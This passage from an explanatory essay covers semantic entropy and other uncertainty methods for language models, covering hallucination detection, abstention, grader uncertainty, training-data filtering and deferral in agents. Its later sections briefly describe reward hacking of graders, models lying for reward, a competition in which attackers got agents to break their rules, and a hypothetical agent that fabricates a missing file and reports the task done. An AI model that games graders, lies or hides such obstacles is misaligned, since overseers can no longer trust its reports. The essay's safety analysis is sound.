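Kuhn and colleagues tested the first version on OPT, an open model with 30 billion parameters. The AUROC was 0.83 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 0.77 on CoQA, where the model answers questions about a given passage. Ten answers to a trivia question contained an average of 1.9 different meanings when the model got the question right and 3.9 when it got it wrong.

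The 2024 paper covers six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered 400 questions from each of five datasets: trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and school arithmetic. Farquhar and colleagues withheld the passages that accompany some of these questions, because the models made too few errors to study when given them. The table gives the average AUROC over the 30 combinations of model and dataset.

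| Method | How it estimates uncertainty | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Spread of sampled answers over meanings | 0.790 |
| P(True) | Shows the model its own answers and asks whether the best one is true | 0.698 |
| Ordinary entropy | Spread of sampled answers over wordings | 0.691 |
| Embedding regression | A classifier trained on the model's internal state and known right and wrong answers | 0.687 |

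The trained classifier did worse when the test questions came from a different dataset than its training questions. This is a serious weakness for Gal's purpose, because his argument assumes that systems will receive unfamiliar inputs. Semantic entropy needs no labelled examples, so it has no training set for new questions to differ from. P(True) improved as the models got larger, and Farquhar and colleagues accept that it may become more competitive when used with very capable models.

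They also measured accuracy on the questions left after a system refuses the most uncertain ones. Semantic entropy gave the best accuracy of the methods compared, averaged over all possible cut-offs. In a harder test, GPT-4 wrote short biographies of 21 people with little coverage online. The biographies contained 150 factual claims, 45 of them false. For each claim, a language model wrote six questions that the claim would answer, GPT-4 answered each question three more times, and the researchers averaged the entropies. When up to about 20% of the claims were rejected, this method left the most accurate set of claims. Beyond that point, P(True) was slightly more accurate.

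OATML's accompanying blog post, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, estimates that the method takes roughly ten times the computation of a single answer, because it generates about five samples and compares them. That may be too much for a casual question, but for a legal or medical question the expense is small compared with the cost of a professional's time.

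### Exam questions in women's health

The method has had one test close to clinical use. *Measuring large language model uncertainty in women's health using semantic entropy*, a 2025 study by Penny-Dimri, Bachmann, Gal and colleagues, applied it to 1,670 questions based on the membership exams of the UK's Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists. The questions were in a private database, so they were probably not in GPT-4o's training data. GPT-4o answered each question ten times. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.62 for perplexity, a standard measure of how improbable an answer's wording is under the model.

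The preprint *Reducing Large Language Model Safety Risks in Women’s Health using Semantic Entropy* (2025) reports that GPT-4o correctly answered about half of the questions, and 39% of those that called for clinical reasoning. A model this unreliable needs a way to flag its errors.

Three specialists then judged the answers to 105 of the questions. Semantic entropy scored 0.97 against their verdicts, and perplexity scored 0.57, which is close to chance. The 0.76 from the full set seems a safer guide than the 0.97, because the specialists found the sorting by meaning fully correct for only 30% of the questions, and their verdicts varied with how the researchers chose the answer to be judged. Where all ten answers supposedly had one meaning, the specialists marked 90% right when the choice was based on the largest group and 57% right when it was based on the lowest perplexity. These two figures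 should have matched if the ten answers really had meant the same thing.

### How many good answers does refusal cost?

All of these scores measure how well a method ranks wrong answers as more uncertain than right ones, not how well it is calibrated. Kuhn and colleagues chose AUROC because checking calibration would require the total probability of every way to phrase the right answer, which nobody can compute. So a rule like "defer above 7%" needs labelled questions to convert semantic entropy into a chance of error. Shen (2026) proves in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* that such a conversion does not change the AUROC as long as it keeps the scores in the same order.

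Using a ranking of this quality to filter out errors means withholding many correct answers too. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) find in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that published AUROC values for realistic factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85, whatever the method. They simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71. To bring errors down to 5%, it had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, it still had to withhold about 28%, and the loss became negligible only from about 0.95.

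Out of 1,000 questions, the simulated model would answer 750 correctly and withhold about 390 of those answers, along with at least 200 of its 250 wrong ones. A person who took over the withheld questions would receive around 600. Total errors would fall as long as the person got fewer than about a third of the withheld questions wrong, which a specialist should manage easily. But the specialist would be answering more than half of all the questions. Deferring this often suits a service where questions are few and errors are serious, but it would be unworkable for a public chatbot. None of the semantic entropy experiments described above passed the uncertain questions to a person, so the benefit remains an inference.

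Asking the model how sure it is takes less computation, but Shen's results for this method are poor. Eleven small open models answered multiple-choice questions and stated a confidence for each answer. The AUROC, which measures how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, ranged from 0.47 to 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. One model answered 89% of a set of science questions correctly, but its AUROC on them was only 0.51. The median stated confidence was at least 80% for every model on every test, including models that did no better than guessing.

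### Wrong in the same way every time

The third row of the Canberra table shows the main limit of semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. If a model learned a falsehood from its training data, or reasons badly in a systematic way, its answers will agree with each other and the entropy will be low. OATML advises that a low score lets a user be moderately confident only of having ruled out a careless error. Farquhar and colleagues believe that these consistent errors have different mechanisms from confabulations and need separate remedies.

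No deferral threshold will catch such errors, so it matters a great deal how common they are. In the women's health study, answers with a single meaning were wrong about 10% of the time by the more favourable of the specialists' two sets of marks, and 43% of the time by the other. These are rough estimates, because the percentages imply that there were only 21 such questions. Shen's tests include TruthfulQA, a set of questions written so that popular misconceptions point to the wrong answer. The smallest model scored 22%, below the roughly 26% expected from random guessing, which suggests that the misconceptions were pulling it towards the wrong option.

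Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, examined the probabilities that nine Qwen and Llama models assigned to the first token of a short answer. In 16% of the smallest models' wrong answers, at least a fifth of the probability was on the first token of a correct answer. The same was true of 47% of wrong answers from the largest Llama model, which has 70 billion parameters. Yeom and colleagues conclude that larger models often answer wrongly despite having the correct answer.

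The higher figures probably overstate this. In about 80% of these cases, the model started with a token that fitted the right answer but continued wrongly, for example writing "Adam Levine" where the answer was Adam Smith. A high probability for "Adam" is weak evidence that the model gave a high probability to "Adam Smith". The model passed over the right first token in between 3% and 10% of wrong answers, and that share also tended to rise with model size.

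When the first token was wrong, its average probability rose from 0.31 in the smallest Qwen model to 0.57 in the largest. In versions of the models without instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a text predictor into a helpful assistant, it stayed near 0.30 at every size. An answer whose first token has a probability of 0.57 will still vary between samples, so semantic entropy could catch many of these errors. But if the trend continues, repeated wrong answers will agree more often, and semantic entropy will become a weaker signal of error.

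Other signals might help when a model's repeated answers agree. In *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) describe a mathematics question for which a very small model's sampled answers all gave the same wrong result. Semantic uncertainty was low, but the model's internal state lay close to a direction associated with uncertainty. This is only one example, and methods that read internal states usually need labelled examples, so they may be unreliable on unfamiliar questions.

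### Why models guess instead of abstaining

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes models' failure to reply "I don't know", even when sampling can reveal that they are unsure, to the way developers train and grade them. The first stage of training can be expected to leave some errors, because a model that cannot tell a false statement from a true one will sometimes produce the false one. These errors persist because most benchmarks reward guessing.

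Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, and admitting ignorance earns zero. If the test instead subtracted one point for a wrong answer, the same guess would lose 0.8 points on average, and guessing would raise the average score only when the chance of being right was above 50%. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to move toward this kind of scoring. They think adding separate hallucination tests will achieve little while the most-watched leaderboards still reward guesses.

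The training method TruthRL uses similar incentives, giving a model +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares it with a model without this training that refuses whenever its semantic entropy is too high, with both set to refuse the same share of questions. Across three models and three datasets, 84.6% of the questions refused on the basis of semantic entropy were ones the model would have got wrong, compared with 84.3% for TruthRL and 59.5% for a threshold on the plain probability of the answer.

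TruthRL still made fewer errors overall, because the training had also improved its answers. But its refusal rate barely changed when Zhang and colleagues retrained it with different rewards for abstaining. A threshold outside the model is easier to adjust, so a hospital could set a stricter one than a search engine would. This favours Gal's original design, which separates the uncertainty estimate and the decision to defer from the prediction.

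*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied how the choice between answering and abstaining arises inside ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. It compared each model's strongest tendency to start an answer with its strongest tendency to start a phrase such as "I don't know". On questions with no available answer, the models leaned towards answering 27% of the time on average, ranging from 11% to 41%. Nguyen and colleagues traced the choice to a small part of each network, typically about 5% of its components. Components in the earlier layers push towards answering, and later ones push against it, often too weakly to reverse the decision.

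A small classifier using these components made the right choice 12 percentage points more often than the model did. So at least some of the information needed for abstaining is in the network but does not reach the output. This supports Gal's premise that a model's uncertainty can be estimated, even when the model's words do not express it.

### Hallucination and abstention in frontier models

Most of the models in these experiments are small or old. Yona and colleagues plot results for frontier models, working without a search engine, on SimpleQA Verified, a 2025 set of short factual questions. Most of these models rarely refuse to answer, so they give many wrong answers. The few that make fewer errors do so by refusing often, which also reduces their correct answers. No model in the plot combines high accuracy with few errors. The analysis dates from May 2026, and newer models may do better.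 But in September, Nguyen and colleagues still described abstention as an open problem for frontier models that neither larger models nor longer reasoning reliably solves.

Yona and colleagues argue that models have recently become more accurate mostly by storing more facts, and have improved less at recognising which facts they lack. If so, newer models will need to defer less often, but their remaining errors will be no easier to find.

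*WHBench* (2026) tested 22 models on clinical questions in women's health. The share of responses with unsafe advice or an unsafe omission ranged from 12.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 90.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These are not hallucination rates, since a response can be true in every sentence and still leave out a warning the patient needs. Semantic entropy is badly suited to detecting such omissions, because a model that leaves out the same warning every time gives consistent answers.

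Because refusing to answer loses so many good answers, Yona and colleagues propose that models should answer and say how uncertain they are, much as Gal wanted the dog website to label a cat photo instead of rejecting it. They define "I am uncertain" to mean that the model would probably give a conflicting answer if asked again, which is close to what semantic entropy measures. The user would then decide whether to check the answer. A model that is consistently wrong would still sound certain. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and think that only giving the model more knowledge will remove them.

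## From unreliable answers to the safety of frontier AI

When the semantic entropy paper appeared in June 2024, its first author, Sebastian Farquhar, warned that AI's most dangerous failures come when a system "does something bad but is confident and systematic". His remark is in *AI ‘hallucination’ research led by Yarin Gal and team appears in Nature*, a news item from Christ Church, Gal's Oxford college. By then Gal was also working for the British government on risks that include such failures.

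### Gal's work in government

Gal became research director of the UK's Frontier AI Taskforce in September 2023 and kept his post at Oxford. The taskforce's first progress report, Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), describes its mission as building a team inside government to evaluate the risks of the most capable models. Its examples include a model good enough at writing software to increase cybersecurity threats and one good enough at biology to increase biosecurity threats, so the danger in both cases comes from a system that works well.

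Gal founded the Safeguards team at the taskforce, according to OATML. The taskforce later became the AI Safety Institute and is now the AI Security Institute. Gal was one of the institute's research directors and is now an expert adviser there. In a February 2025 talk, *Safeguards in 2025+*, Xander Davies, a researcher at the institute, described its safeguards work as protecting AI systems against misuse and attacks.

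Gal has since spoken at two machine-learning conferences about subjects that seem close to both halves of his work. In December 2025 he gave *Hallucinations, jailbreaks, and beyond* at a NeurIPS workshop on machine learning and regulation. (A jailbreak is a way of getting round a model's safety rules.) In July 2026 he addressed an ICML workshop on uncertainty in agentic AI systems, which carry out tasks over many steps. NeurIPS gives only a title for the first talk, and ICML lists the second as *Yarin Gal invited talk*, with no abstract, so his group's papers are a better guide to where the uncertainty argument still applies.

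### Estimating a grader's doubt

Developers often improve a model's reasoning with reinforcement learning, using a second model to grade its work. If the grader looks only at the final answer, it can reward a solution that reaches the right result through faulty steps. A process reward model grades each step instead. But this grader is also a trained network, and the model in training may learn to exploit the grader's flaws, which is called reward hacking. Gal had distinguished reward hacking from his own concerns in his thesis.

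*Uncertainty-aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (Ye, Melo and colleagues, 2025), which Gal co-wrote, estimates how uncertain the grader is about each step. Its method, CoT Entropy, adapts semantic entropy. "CoT" stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

1. Show the grader the problem, the solution so far and the next step. Ask for a short critique, then a verdict on whether the step contains an error. Do this ten times.
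2. Sort the responses into two groups by verdict.
3. Add up the probabilities of the verdicts in each group, rescale them to sum to 1, and compute the entropy.

If the result is 0.7 for "no error" and 0.3 for "error", the entropy is 0.61 nats, close to the maximum of 0.69. At 0.98 and 0.02, the entropy is only 0.10 nats.

Ye and colleagues tested this on 1,152 steps from GPT-4's solutions to 150 competition mathematics problems. CoT Entropy had an AUROC of 0.680 for identifying the grader's mistakes, compared with 0.661 for the best alternative and 0.521 for random scores. The difference between the top two methods is about as large as the variation between runs, so it is weak evidence that CoT Entropy is better.

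The grader performed poorly. It judged 77% of steps correctly, but a grader that approved every step would have scored 89%, because only 129 steps contained errors. The published scores imply that it caught about 87 of those errors and wrongly flagged about 218 correct steps. Its grading improved when the researchers set aside the steps with the highest entropy, but the AUROC was only 0.68, so many of its mistakes had no higher entropy than its correct judgments.

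Ye and colleagues also divided the uncertainty into epistemic and aleatoric parts. The epistemic part, which measures how much the verdict varies with the critique, identified mistakes almost as well as the total uncertainty. They conclude that most of the mistakes they detected came from gaps in the grader's knowledge. This result may partly be an effect of the method, since a model that has just written a critique usually gives the matching verdict, which leaves little aleatoric uncertainty.

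They leave the use of these estimates against reward hacking to future work. This could work where the grader is unsure about the steps a model has learned to exploit. But if a faulty step reliably convinces the grader, all ten critiques will approve it and the entropy will be close to zero.

### Asking people about doubtful comparisons

Developers also train models on human judgements. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and a preference model learns to predict which one they will choose. It gives the answers scores r₁ and r₂, and the predicted probability that people prefer the first is

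p = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

A lead of 1 in the score gives a probability of 73%. The developer can then train a chatbot to produce answers with high scores.

Human comparisons are expensive, so *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to choose the ones most worth paying for. Gal, a co-author, had done something similar with handwritten digits in 2017. This is a form of deferral during training, because a person decides the cases where the model is most uncertain.

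Melo and colleagues placed several small networks on top of a fixed language model and measured how much the networks disagreed about each comparison. On a dataset of Reddit post summaries, choosing comparisons by disagreement alone worked no better than choosing at random. The system had to pick a whole batch before learning from any of it, and about 30% of a typical batch repeated a post already in it. So they added a second term to the score to favour prompts unlike those already chosen.

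With both terms, the preference model needed 33% fewer comparisons than with random choice to predict people's preferences on Reddit equally well. On summaries of news articles, which were outside its training data, it needed 68% fewer. The reduction on Reddit stayed at 31–33% with base models of 70 and 140 billion parameters.

This is a clear practical gain, but uncertainty was a poor guide to whom or what to ask until the researchers corrected for repetition. People also typically agree on such comparisons only 60–75% of the time, so asking another person will not always settle a doubtful case. Melo and colleagues measured how well the model predicted preferences, but did not test whether a chatbot trained on those predictions would behave better.

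### When the danger is what a model knows

Someone who wants to misuse a model benefits when its answers are correct and confident. A rule that defers uncertain answers would let the confident ones through.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which Gal co-authored, studies a safeguard for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Once such a model is public, its developer cannot monitor its use or withdraw every copy. Developers can train a model to withhold dangerous knowledge, but further training can usually undo this within a few hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues therefore tried to prevent the model from learning the knowledge at all.

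They filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data. They first flagged documents using a list of keywords, and in one version they then used a small classifier to select which of these to remove. The strictest version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training set. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

The resulting models, with 6.9 billion parameters, did poorly on questions used as a proxy for dangerous biological knowledge and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on related text, more than ten times as many as models with the existing safeguards. But they could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. A second safeguard helped with this, though none of the defences withstood every combined attack in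 the tests. O'Brien and colleagues recommend combining several defences.

Here, a gap in the model's knowledge serves as the safeguard, whereas on the dog website such a gap was the problem. The safeguard does not use uncertainty estimates.

Attackers also differ from accidents because they can keep searching for an input on which the system is both wrong and confident. In a competition described in a paper Gal co-wrote, participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI agents to break their rules, according to the summary in OATML's publication list. More than 60,000 succeeded. That is only about one in 30, but nearly all the agents broke most of the rules tested within 10 to 100 attempts.

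### Deception and unreported obstacles

Farquhar and colleagues separate confabulations from cases in which a model "lies" in pursuit of a reward. They say their method does not help when outputs are "systematically bad". That includes a lie that the model tells the same way every time. They claim progress on only part of scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work is hard for people to check.

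Omissions are even harder to detect this way. Suppose an agent cannot find a file it needs, makes up a replacement, and reports that it has finished the analysis. If asked for the report again, it may again fail to mention that the file was missing. A reviewer could discover the problem by comparing the report with a log of the agent's actions, but low uncertainty about the report would give the reviewer no reason to check.

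The agent might have been uncertain earlier, when it failed to find the file. This is one reason to estimate uncertainty at each step instead of only at the end.

### Deferral over many steps

An agent can take dozens of actions in one task, and a small risk at each step adds up. If every step has an independent 1% chance of a serious error that nobody catches, the chance of at least one such error in 50 steps is about 39%. Withholding the final answer may also be too late, because the agent may already have changed files or spent money.

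Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026), in *ReDAct*, tested deferral at single steps. They are not part of Gal's group, and their system passes decisions to a larger model, not to a person. It works as follows:

1. A small, cheap model reasons about the situation and proposes an action.
2. The system computes an uncertainty score from the probabilities of the tokens in the proposed action. The best score was perplexity.
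3. If the score is above a threshold, a large model reasons about the situation from scratch and chooses the action instead.

The researchers used 100 practice tasks to set the threshold so that the large model would take over about five times per task. They scored the action because its uncertainty predicted mistakes better than uncertainty about the written reasoning. On 2,411 steps that GPT-5.2 had labelled as right or wrong, the perplexity of the action had an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.62 for the reasoning.

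They then ran the system on 400 household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulator, and 200 navigation tasks in MiniGrid, a world made of squares. The table gives the share of tasks completed with Qwen3-80B as the small model and GPT-5.2 as the large one.

| Who chooses the actions | ALFWorld | MiniGrid |
|---|---|---|
| Small model only | 68.3% | 85.5% |
| Large model takes over at random steps | 77.0% | 93.0% |
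| Large model takes over at uncertain steps | 80.8% | 95.0% |
| Large model only | 78.3% | 99.0% |

In ALFWorld, deferring about 15% of steps was enough to match the large model, and the run cost about $16 instead of $45. In MiniGrid, the combined system remained 4 percentage points behind. The rows for random deferral matter most for Gal's argument because they show that most of the improvement came from letting a better model take some of the steps, and that choosing those steps by uncertainty added only 2 to 4 points.

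Deferral can also come too late. In ALFWorld, the small model deferred mostly late in a task, which Piatrashyn and colleagues attribute to its growing uncertainty as it went further down a bad path. Late deferral is acceptable in a simulated kitchen, but it would not restore a database that the model had already deleted. For irreversible actions like this, a rule that always requires approval seems safer than an uncertainty threshold, much as a map-based restriction would have been simpler for Autopilot.

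If a person replaced the large model, they would be interrupted about five times per task and would have to read the history before each decision. As with drivers, the benefit would depend on their attention and on how much time they had.

Fixed rules can also outperform case-by-case decisions for statistical reasons. In *A Regime Theory of Controller Class Selection for LLM Action Decisions*, Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared ways to decide whether a model should answer, look something up, defer or abstain. On two sets of questions about images, each with around 1,000 examples, deciding case by case gave the best results. On a set of 203 logic problems, it did slightly worse than always taking the same action, with an average loss of 0.755 against 0.752. Sorting the problems into a few groups and choosing one action for each group reduced the loss to 0.720.

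Their theory suggests that case-by-case decisions would have needed about 1,900 logic problems to be dependable. The number grows with the inverse square of the signal's margin over the break-even point, so halving the margin quadruples the number of examples needed. An organisation that deploys an agent on a new kind of task may have far fewer examples.

### A foundation or one safeguard among several?

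*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024) presents the uncertainty argument to policymakers. Tim Rudner is a former graduate student in Gal's group, and Helen Toner is a director at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. They want systems that "know what they don't know", so that these systems are useful where they perform well and harmless where they do not.

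They acknowledge that engineers who train a self-driving car in San Francisco can prepare it for snow if they know it is going to Boston, but cannot list every surprise it might meet. The engineers also cannot simply add a "none of the above" option, because they have no data covering everything that would belong in it. Some methods offer mathematical guarantees. Conformal prediction, for example, can give a range that contains the right answer 95% of the time, but only if new cases resemble the old ones. The guarantee therefore fails in unfamiliar situations, where it would be most useful.

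Nobody can verify in advance that a system will recognise an entirely new situation, which is the most important point for policy. A regulator could ask for tests of a system's uncertainty estimates but could not reasonably ask for proof that the estimates will always work. Rudner and Toner describe the methods for producing these estimates as an "additional safety layer" and warn against a false sense of confidence.

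*The Determinants of Controllable AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the lack of robust uncertainty estimates the "foundational" limitation of language models. It argues that users who cannot tell which outputs to trust have to check them all, which rules out automating most complex work. This is a strong argument about reliability, because an agent with a dependable uncertainty estimate at each step could work alone most of the time and stop when it needed help.

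Gal's argument is overstated as an account of safety in general. Even if uncertainty were measured perfectly, it would be low when a model gave accurate but harmful instructions or told a lie it had every reason to repeat. A defender could answer that systems should also estimate their uncertainty about what people want, and ask before doing something people might reject. Melo and colleagues built a preference model that produces roughly this kind of estimate, but they used it only to choose training questions, not to stop actions.

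The evidence fits the more modest reading better. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a medical review, treats semantic entropy as one of several "layered safeguards", along with methods such as drawing answers from approved sources. If two safeguards each miss 10% of false answers, together they could miss as few as 1% if their failures are independent, but still 10% if they fail on the same cases. Adding layers also does little if they address different dangers. An uncertainty check doesn't help when a data filter lets dangerous knowledge through, so protection against misuse needs several layers of its own.
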